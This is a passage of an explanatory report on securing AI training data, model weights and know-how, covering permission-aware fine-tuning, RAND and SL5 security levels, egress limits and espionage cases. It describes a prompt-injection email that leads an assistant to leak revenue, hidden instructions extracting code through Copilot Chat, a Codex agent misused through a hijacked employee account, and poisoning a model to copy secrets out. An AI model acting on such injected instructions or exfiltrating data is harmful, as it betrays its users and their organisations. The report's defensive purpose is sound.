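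Bhatt and colleagues also extend the principle to people who read a model's output without using the model. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, whose email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching date. The assistant suggests 7 May, Alice notices nothing odd and sends the reply, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million. This attack targets documents that the assistant retrieves, but a fine-tuned model could leak its training data through the same kind of reply. They would therefore use a fine-tuned model only if everyone in the exchange may read all its fine-tuning documents, and otherwise use a public model. People at other companies will usually lack that access, so a sales team that writes mostly to customers would get little benefit from a fine-tuned email assistant.

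### When permissions change after training

The older theory largely avoided this problem. Sandhu notes that security labels usually stay fixed once assigned, an assumption known as tranquility. In a company, however, people change teams and document owners edit access lists every day.

Suppose C loses access to d3 after the company has trained a model on d1, d2 and d3. The company can recalculate the list of permitted users, which now contains only A and B, and block C at once. Retraining is necessary only if C still needs a model, in which case the company would train another on d1 and d2. Wutschitz and colleagues, however, say that models fine-tuned for particular groups need retraining when permissions change. If D gains access to d2 and d3, D can use the existing model immediately.

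However, recalculating permissions makes access easy to lose when a model has many training documents. If a model was trained on 10,000 documents, a user loses access to it as soon as any owner removes them from one document's access list. An owner who restricts a single file to two people shuts everyone else out of the model. The company must then withdraw a working tool from a department, pay to retrain it, or knowingly declassify the file. Deleted documents are harder to handle, because their influence stays in the weights regardless of who can access the model.

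Copilot Tuning ties a model's permissions most closely to those of its training data at the time of training. When the product launched, Microsoft's Ranveer Chandra (2025) wrote in *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* that a tuned model preserves the access lists of its training data, and that the product checks who can use the model against who can access the data. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the product copies the selected documents into a snapshot that records their access lists at the time of tuning. Later changes to the documents do not update the snapshot, and the customer's policies on data loss and retention do not apply to it. The owner of the resulting agent can change who may use it at any time, and the guide does not mention any new check against the documents' current access lists. An older Microsoft FAQ advised customers to treat each model as a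 copy of its training data.

Customers therefore have to manage later changes themselves. An administrator can block an agent immediately or delete it, which also deletes the model and the snapshot. Bhatt and colleagues say that changing permissions and access lists that were wrong from the start are among the problems still to solve.

Microsoft has kept the principle in its newer products. Its *Frontier Tuning* (2026), which announced a broader tuning service in June, promises that models will inherit the customer's access controls. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an IT company's copy of a Microsoft notice, Microsoft planned to stop new tuning in Copilot Tuning by 20 August 2026 while it moved the feature to another product. A preview was planned from September and general release from December. Models that customers had already tuned would keep running, but their permissions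 may by now be out of date.

### Keeping private documents out of the weights

Retrieval avoids most of these difficulties. The company uses a model trained only on public data, and for each question the system fetches relevant documents that the user is allowed to read and adds them to the prompt. Revoking a permission takes effect at the next question.

Wutschitz and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on about 40,000 scientific articles, treating authors as users who could read only their own papers. They measured how well the model predicted the rest of an abstract from its first tenth, using perplexity, for which lower is better. The public model scored 10.9, a model fine-tuned on the whole collection scored 10.6, and the public model with retrieval from the authors' other papers scored 9.71. On a second collection, the public model scored 12.6. Retrieval improved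 this to 10.6, but fine-tuning on everything worsened it to 13.9.

The researchers also fine-tuned a personalised model for each of 50 abstracts, using the papers that the abstract's authors could read. These models scored 8.50 on the first collection, against 8.42 for retrieval from the same papers. Both scores benefit because those papers included the article whose abstract the model was predicting. The results still suggest that a company can often get the value of its private documents without putting them into a model's weights, at least for tasks like this one.

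Retrieval cannot replace all training. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that retrieval works well for specific facts, but that fine-tuning is better for learning a writing style, specialised terms or a large body of material. Long prompts also take more computation to process, and it is unclear how a model that classifies images would use retrieved examples.

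### Separate adapters for separate permissions

Tiwari and colleagues instead keep private data in the weights but divide the weights by permission. They sort the training data into security domains, each with its own access rule, and train a separate adapter on each domain. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a larger base model. When a user asks a question, the system selects a few relevant adapters from those the user may access and combines their outputs or weights.

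In the worked example, the company could group documents with identical lists and train four adapters: one on d1, one on d2 and d3, one on d4, and one on d5. A and B could use the first three, C the first two, and D those for d1 and d5. Everyone gets a model, and every document is used. Serving every possible combination of m domains could require as many as 2ᵐ complete models, but only m adapters.

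Selecting the adapters safely is difficult because many modular models use a router that learns from all the training data which module suits which input. Even if the system blocks the forbidden modules, the router's choice among the permitted ones could reveal something about the hidden data. Denning described a similar effect in ordinary programs, called implicit flow, in which a program can disclose a secret through the branch it takes, without copying the secret anywhere. To prevent such leaks from the router, one of Tiwari and colleagues' methods converts the start of the user's text into a list of numbers and compares it only with the lists for domains that the user may access.

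The design was tested on two older language models, GPT-2 and OPT, using online discussions and code repositories as simulated security domains. Perplexity was 38% better on text and 44% to 62% better on code than that of a model trained only on public data. Running the selected adapters in parallel added at most 1.9% to the response time. The company can remove a domain by deleting its adapter, without retraining the others. If the permissions on a document change, only the adapters for its old and new domains need retraining.

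*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar design to organisations that will not share their data. Each trains its own module on a closed dataset, and the modules then work together without joint training. In tests with seven specialised datasets, adding these modules to one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41%. The combined model also did 10.1% better than earlier merging methods. Users can leave out a module, along with the influence of its data, whenever a licence or permission requires it.

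Modules work best when a company has a moderate number of clearly separated domains. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that training an adapter for each of millions of users would be too expensive. Small domains are also a problem, because an adapter trained on a single document, like the one for d4, has little data to learn from.

Some newer systems offer weaker protection. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) links adapters to secret keys that users include in their prompts. With a valid key, the models performed about as well as unprotected ones, and with a wrong or missing key they leaked much less personal information. But the key only selects the adapter. If a company trained that adapter on documents with different access lists, anyone with the key could draw on all of them. The system also needs more work to withstand attackers who adapt to it.

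*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a single shared model and adjusts its internal calculations to match the user's permissions. This reduced permission violations by up to 86.5%, so at least 13.5% remained. The method might be a useful extra precaution, but it does not meet Bhatt and colleagues' standard, because the weights that produce the answer still contain the forbidden information.

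### Base models and permission to hold the files

The principle applies to fine-tuning and offers little guidance on the base model. Bhatt and colleagues start from a publicly pretrained model. Wutschitz and colleagues give public training data and the resulting weights the least strict label, which lets everyone access them. But web pages come without access lists, so treating billions of them as public is an assumption. Some may contain leaked personal details, or text whose licence limits its use. Wutschitz and colleagues also cite a warning that protecting only the fine-tuning stage may not be enough.

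Even if the label is correct, it would let anyone download a model that cost a great deal to train, as long as all its training data was public. No developer that sells access to its models would accept that. Developers protect weights because of what they cost and what they can do, and neither depends on how secret the training data was. The permissions on the data should therefore set an upper limit on who may use a model, and the owner can choose a smaller group. Denning's theory allows this, since information may always flow into a stricter class.

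Web data can also be tampered with. Sandhu describes the Biba model, a counterpart to Bell-LaPadula in which information of low integrity must not flow into objects of high integrity. If this rule were applied strictly, an AI model would be only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy training document. Since strangers can edit parts of the web, almost every base model would get the lowest rating, and a company would have to rely on testing instead.

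Permission to query a model and permission to hold its files also need separate treatment. Wutschitz and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and can run any query. If that person may already read every training document, neither the queries nor the files can disclose anything new about the data, so for confidentiality alone, one rule can cover both. However, when someone loses permission, a company can stop answering their queries but cannot recall files they have downloaded, which is a good reason to let far fewer people hold the files than query the model.

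The difference is clearer with modular models. Tiwari and colleagues' guarantee depends on a system that selects adapters according to the user's permissions, and someone who has all the files can run any adapter without that system. Each adapter file therefore needs the same access list as its training data, and only people authorised for every domain should be able to download the full set.

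## The case for keeping weights in a stricter enclosure

Some security specialists want the weights of the most capable models kept in a separate enclosure, under stricter rules than those for data and code, because a model's value does not depend on how secret its training data was. Much of the later work on this idea builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND.

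### Why single out the weights?

RAND gives two reasons, one about value and one about practicality.

A developer spends heavily on computing power, data and research to produce a set of weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. To run the model, they need only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the file. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. The thief can also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so a theft could endanger the public if the model can help someone make a weapon.

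Weights are easier to guard in practice than source code or training data. An engineer can remember the main features of an architecture, and many researchers need to know them. Training data often come from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of them. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Most people who work with them can use the model or run tools on it without reading the whole file, so strict rules on the file inconvenience relatively few people.

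RAND also considers the security of training data, architecture and source code crucial, but leaves it out of the report. Its two reasons support guarding weights more tightly than most companies would by default, but they don't show that losing the code would do less harm. They also apply to only some models. RAND excludes models whose weights the developer has published and models whose weights are not critical to secure. The second group presumably includes the retailer's model for predicting which customers will leave.

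### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security. From the interviews and published evidence, they listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. Many are familiar, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the original model's answers without touching the weights file. Others have little to do with computers, including bribery, placing an accomplice in a job, and armed break-ins. The list also includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, which would cover a checkpoint left in a storage bucket after training.

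RAND's researchers also sorted attackers into five operational capacities, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. With the experts' help, they scored how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors, usually against a technology company with only basic security. Eight vectors got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher score for OC4 or OC5. A company that designs its controls to stop criminals and disgruntled employees could reasonably ignore those eight, which would leave it exposed to foreign intelligence agencies. These scores are the report's most specific support for the claim that ordinary controls are too weak for the most valuable weights.

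For each capacity, RAND defines a security level (SL) that should stop it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls, an access log, and encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; encryption keys in a management system; monitoring of copies |
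| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Central storage on dedicated devices; access only through software that makes copying harder; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing, which protects weights while a processor is using them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

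Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. The later measures depend on the servers-only rule at SL2, because a company cannot monitor or limit copies on laptops it has lost track of. A central catalogue that controls all access to storage can help a company reach SL2. SL3 is harder to reach this way, because RAND wants even authorised users to work through an interface that reduces the risk of copying. In Unity Catalog, permission to use a registered model also lets the holder download it.

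Much of RAND's advice covers the rest of the organisation's network, including passwords, software updates and staff training. Many of the experts independently stressed that modern, well-run general infrastructure makes the other measures more effective. The enclosure therefore supplements the general controls, and a company with careless password habits would gain little by starting with it.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For the most capable attackers, opinions ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some thought a company could not secure its weights without reducing the number of people authorized to access them to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND offers the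 levels as a rough guide for security teams, and they are more reliable for comparing companies' precautions than for predicting whether a particular attack will fail.

### What Anthropic did in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but adopted them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included filters on the model's answers, but a thief with the weights could run the model without the filters.

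Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main measures among more than 100 new security controls, including two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights signs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval for that request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one employee's account is then less likely to reach the weights. Credential vending also gives temporary access, but a catalogue automatically approves anyone who holds the right grant, without a second person having to agree.

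Fewer people need to make such requests if they have other ways to work. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to give researchers tools that don't require direct access to the weights, and to remove standing high-level access. It also planned to set out decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders.

Anthropic also uses a software allowlist to block unapproved programs on company devices, which it expects will stop less sophisticated malware. The company has tightened the rules for changing code in repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams are responsible for critical parts. Protecting the weights thus required better protection for some of the code. Outside partners that host the models must apply equivalent controls.

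ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in the month it activated ASL-3. Two-party authorisation may still restrain these employees, but the standard does not aim to stop them. RAND's SL3 is more ambitious here because reducing insider risk is one of its key goals.

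### How long it takes to steal a trillion parameters

Anthropic describes one of its controls as more unusual. An egress limit restricts how fast data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. The limit turns the size of the file into an advantage for the defender, even if the intruder has a valid password and has already broken through other defences. The time needed to copy a model over the network is:

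time = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bits per second allowed out

A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, or 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. A thief can halve either time by first converting each parameter to 4 bits, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
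|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 terabytes | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| One trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 1.1 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| A code repository | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes | Under a second |

At 1 Mbit/s, a company has three months to notice the theft of the largest model in the table, but only 13 minutes to notice the theft of its code. The limit protects large weights but does almost nothing for source code. It also does little for adapters, because one with 50 million parameters at two bytes each is as small as the code repository. A company that fine-tunes a public model on private documents may have all its secrets in a file of that size. The limit protects the training data well as a whole, but a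 thief could select 100 megabytes of the most sensitive customer records.

The egress limit has to apply to the combined traffic of the whole enclosure. If ten machines could each send out 1 Mbit/s, a thief who controlled all of them could copy the trillion-parameter model in about nine days. Someone inside the building could also carry the weights out on a drive, so an egress limit needs physical security as well.

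RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right, depending on how much data the enclosure must send out. If a token of text takes up about four bytes, 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers. A public service that produced 10 million tokens a second would need 320 Mbit/s. A thief who secretly used a tenth of that capacity could steal the trillion-parameter model in about three days.

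When Anthropic introduced its limits on outbound data, it called them preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being caught. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual network use. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect other attacks.

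### An enclosure designed against the most capable states

In 2024, RAND thought that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what SL5 might require. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

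Their design places one protected area inside another. The outer area, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links, and the company does its research, training and internal use of models there. Inside it are weight enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Those systems train and run the models, fine-tune them, or examine their internal workings. Stricter rules apply in an enclave:

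- Only approved code may run. Engineers must test and cryptographically sign it beforehand, and the AI chips check the signature.
- Nobody may write and run code interactively.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.
- Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to another enclave. Staff must move anything too large for the cap on encrypted physical media.

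Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian.

A researcher who wants to know why a model makes a certain mistake would write the analysis code in the outer network, where unreviewed experiments can run on confined machines. After testing and signing, the code would run in the enclave, and only the results would come out. This addresses the gap in the retailer's catalogue, where a team that wrote the training code could use it to copy the weights. Review and signing make that harder, and the cap limits the damage if a reviewer misses something. A compromised computer might still leak weights by running several approved operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to prevent this too, but they are unsure whether the available methods will work for normal training and research.

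The cap is meant to work even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attacker. They assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and say that a company where this isn't true must find other controls. The assumption suits their main example, a company whose models are close to automating AI research and are worth more when used internally than when serving customers. Such a company can reduce its outputs further by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers or by combining results inside the enclave. The cap would obstruct training across several sites, a problem they leave unsolved in the draft.

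The design also protects other assets that the draft lists as critical, including research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use to imitate the model. Data from outside must stay in a separate staging area until it passes screening for hidden attacks, though Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Even this very strict scheme therefore puts training data, code and weights behind the same outer wall, with a second wall around the weights.

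### How strict separation fits into NIST's general controls

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the general list of controls that NIST is adapting to AI. Many of these controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. One requires an organisation to isolate specified parts of a system that support specified functions. The draft specifies weight enclaves as the parts, and training, inference and other work that needs direct access to the weights as the functions. It leaves NIST's wording unchanged and adds guidance on what the control means at SL5. The physical cap on outbound data is also guidance, added to an existing control on preventing exfiltration.

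A retailer and a developer of leading models, or two departments of one company, could thus work from the same list and fill in the blanks differently. This weakens the objection that special treatment for weights requires a separate security system with its own vocabulary and auditors.

Applying the same rules inside and outside an air-gapped network does not, however, put both under one regime. An air-gapped network cannot get temporary credentials from a cloud catalogue or continuously send its logs to the company's usual monitoring system, so it needs its own sign-in service, permissions and logs, which someone has to keep consistent with those outside. When an engineer leaves, for example, removing their name from the main staff directory would not by itself end their access to the isolated network. Within that network, a company could still use one regime for all three assets and add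 the enclave's restrictions for the weights.

### What Anthropic has committed to since

Current and former staff of several AI companies contributed to the SL5 draft, including the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Contributing does not imply that they endorse the whole draft, nor does it commit their companies to adopting it.

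Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. For the industry as a whole, it recommends stronger protections, and says security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 would probably be necessary for models that could either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams.

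Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally made a firmer commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The change could matter soon, because Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027.

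Anthropic has moved closer to isolating its models. In its 2025 report on ASL-3, it said it might eventually have to restrict weights and other key assets to air-gapped networks, and described egress limits as a step in that direction. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a project to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with a few limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company doubted such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the accompanying physical security.

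Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It plans to do this while also more tightly isolating the systems that run its models. Combining the two will take some care, because information from the isolated systems has to reach the central log, and every channel that carries it out is a possible route for theft.

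### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's framework includes the protection of weights. Under the act as passed in 2025, large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. That provision does not mention training data or source code, and it prescribes no particular control. Developers can be fined for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, which gives them some incentive to promise little.

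Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. The act counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft before anyone misused the model might have no duty under this rule to report it. In a policy proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a broader definition that would include any unauthorised removal or malicious modification of a covered model's weights.

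In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the code's safety and security chapter, published in 2025, signatories agree to protect their riskiest models, and the physical infrastructure that holds them, from theft and unauthorised access. The chapter's detailed recommendations focus on unreleased weights and include keeping a register of everywhere the weights are stored, encrypting them, and restricting the software that people can use to access them. The more general recommendations, such as keeping intruders off the network, also protect training data and source code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft that developers can adapt, draws mainly on this chapter.

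GovAI reports that companies' safety frameworks were a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which may explain why the rules focus on weights, as the companies do. Under SB 53, a developer could guard its weights closely and still keep its most valuable training methods in a repository that every engineer can read.

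## The case for protecting code and know-how by compartments

A company can keep its model weights in an isolated enclosure and still have the knowledge of how it made them stolen. Some security specialists think that knowledge is easier to steal than the weights. They want developers to divide it into compartments, which are groups of people, documents and systems cut off from one another so that nobody has access to all of it.

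RAND set out this approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to its report on weights. The sequel covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as new architectures, ways of cleaning data, fine-tuning methods, and tricks for running a finished model at lower cost. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

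### Why know-how is easy to steal

A training recipe, meaning the techniques and settings used in a training run, may exist in repository code, design documents, company chat and the memories of the people who devised it. A thief needs only one of these, so locking the repository does little good if the same recipe is in the chat. For this reason, RAND's researchers did not assign particular controls to particular types of know-how.

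Know-how can also be very small. At an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, the largest models would take months to copy out, but two pages of text would take about a twentieth of a second. Some know-how is larger, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but the most valuable ideas are not always the largest. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

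Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that was two years behind and stole all the missing methods could match the leader with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. The actual gain from theft would be smaller, because researchers published many of the methods behind the estimate.

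A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards. Weights are therefore more valuable to a small criminal group that can't train models, while a well-equipped rival may gain more from a training method. Some fine-tuning and prompting techniques are exceptions, because even a small team can afford to apply them to a public model.

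### How RAND assessed the threats

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and reviewed published work on AI progress, espionage and intellectual property theft. The experts rated how feasible each attack would be for each of the five classes of attacker in RAND's earlier report, and how well defences would work. The researchers then used the two sets of ratings to calculate "gap scores" and find where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong. They adjusted the levels accordingly.

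Most of the experts worked in security, and RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than how restrictions affect research. RAND's researchers also did not estimate how much damage the theft of any particular method would do.

They identified 44 attack vectors. Of these, 38 came from the report on weights and six were new:

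- drawing secrets out of an employee in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place

Only the last of these depends on an AI system. The experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the 44, including those that exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about attacks that work through people, and about employees who reveal too much at conferences or social events.

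AI coding assistants are a further risk. An assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may suggest code from a repository its user is not allowed to open. An outsider could also exploit such access. In 2025, security researchers extracted source code and passwords from private repositories by hiding instructions in material that GitHub's Copilot Chat would process.

### How compartments tighten

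RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to counter the same five classes of attacker as its levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Compartments begin informally at ISL2 and become stricter at each higher level.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than its competitors' methods. Dr Chen, from the team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

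| Level | How the company separates know-how | What happens to Dr Chen's request |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments, but secure sign-in and logged communications | She reads the full recipe in the training team's repository, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Compartments have code names and membership lists, which the access system enforces | A member of the training compartment writes a summary that omits the techniques; monitoring software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two compartments |
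| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks copies of sensitive files | Two people approve the transfer; her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her |
| ISL5 | The most sensitive compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | She doesn't know who works in the other compartment; administrators pass on her request, and the summary arrives on a physical drive |

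A company can reach ISL3 within a shared regime. The system that controls access to datasets and models can also check whether someone belongs to a compartment, and RAND recommends attribute-based rules and temporary privileges for ISL3. The main gap is that Unity Catalog doesn't cover code repositories, and no catalogue controls what people say in meetings.

ISL4 is harder to combine with a central catalogue. RAND calls for separate keys for each compartment, separate key-management services where feasible, and as few shared databases as possible. A catalogue that can issue credentials for every compartment's storage would be the kind of shared point of failure that ISL4 is meant to remove. At ISL5, the top compartments share no network, so no single running system could control access to them all, although a company could still write one set of rules for them.

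The file tracking at ISL4 resembles Denning's labels, which follow information from one object to another. If Dr Chen writes a document based on the summary, the operating system marks that document as sensitive too and blocks attempts to save it to a USB stick, but it cannot track what she remembers.

In RAND's example, an attacker who controlled every server in Dr Chen's compartment at ISL4 would learn nothing about the training compartment beyond what is in the summary. RAND says the attacker would learn nothing at all, which is slightly too strong. A series of summaries might eventually reveal much of the recipe, so the company has to approve each transfer and also monitor what passes between compartments over time. A compartment cannot keep the recipe from the people who wrote it, but it does limit a disloyal member of the training team to that team's secrets.

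### Where the controls for weights and know-how diverge

At the lowest level, ISL1, protecting know-how takes little beyond what a company should already do for its weights. Strong sign-in, password rules and disk encryption protect both. ISL1 adds only four measures, including software that detects intruders and a default ban on macros (small programs inside office documents).

The two sets of controls first differ at level 2, where weights must stay on servers. Researchers can't confine ideas to servers, because they type them, discuss them and sketch them on whiteboards. RAND therefore recommends encrypting any device that holds sensitive know-how, managing employees' phones centrally and training staff to be discreet.

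At the higher levels, the controls affect employees' lives. ISL4 calls for soundproof rooms, limits on foreign travel and reviews of what staff publish. At ISL5, some employees might have to live on or next to the site. A weight enclave also restricts the people who work with it, but most of its rules concern the weight file and the machines that can read it.

A company can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. The reverse would make little sense, since each insight level includes the weight controls of the same level. Access to weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a company that wants to protect its know-how has to protect its weights too. RAND's argument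 for compartments therefore supports adding to the controls around the weights and gives no reason to relax them.

### The Google engineer who copied trade secrets

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used privileged access as an employee to take more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Ding uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

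A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The stolen documents described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. The Justice Department's list of the trade secrets includes no model weights. Ding had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

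Prosecutors said Ding transferred more than 1,000 files and roughly 14,000 pages in all, with 105 documents at the core of the case, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*. They said he disguised the transfers to avoid Google's security systems.

The Ding case supports RAND's warning about insiders but fits its subject only in part, because RAND's definition covers methods for training across many chips and leaves out computing hardware, which made up much of what Ding took. Compartments would have reduced the theft only if Ding took documents that his job didn't require. For documents an engineer does need, RAND relies on other measures at ISL3, such as limits on where files can go and software that looks for unusual spikes in an employee's access to data. An upload to an account on the company's own cloud service may be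 harder to recognise as theft than one to an outside service.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code through an employee's AI coding agent. In their account, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe a chain of permissions that began on a public help forum. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explains the main steps:

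1. The researchers uploaded a specially made image to the forum. A flaw in the software that processed images let them take control of the forum's server.
2. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets people use one account for several services, then gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Some of those people worked for OpenAI.
3. One employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a connection to the company's private code on GitHub, a service that stores code.
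4. The researchers told Codex to open a harmless pull request, which is a proposal to change code, in OpenAI's main internal repository.

They stopped there, without reading the source code, and reported the flaws. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500.

The researchers had no permission of their own to use the repository. They used the employee's, which the employee's agent could also use. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the same sign-on system manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems. Shared identities are an advantage when an employee leaves, but here they connected a public forum to private code.

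Deutscher also cites sources who told *The Wall Street Journal* that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), it holds the core source code for all the company's AI systems. The researchers did not reach any weights, but they did not test how far the account's access went. The pull request proves less than a theft would have, because it shows only that they could propose a change, which someone at OpenAI might still have had to approve.

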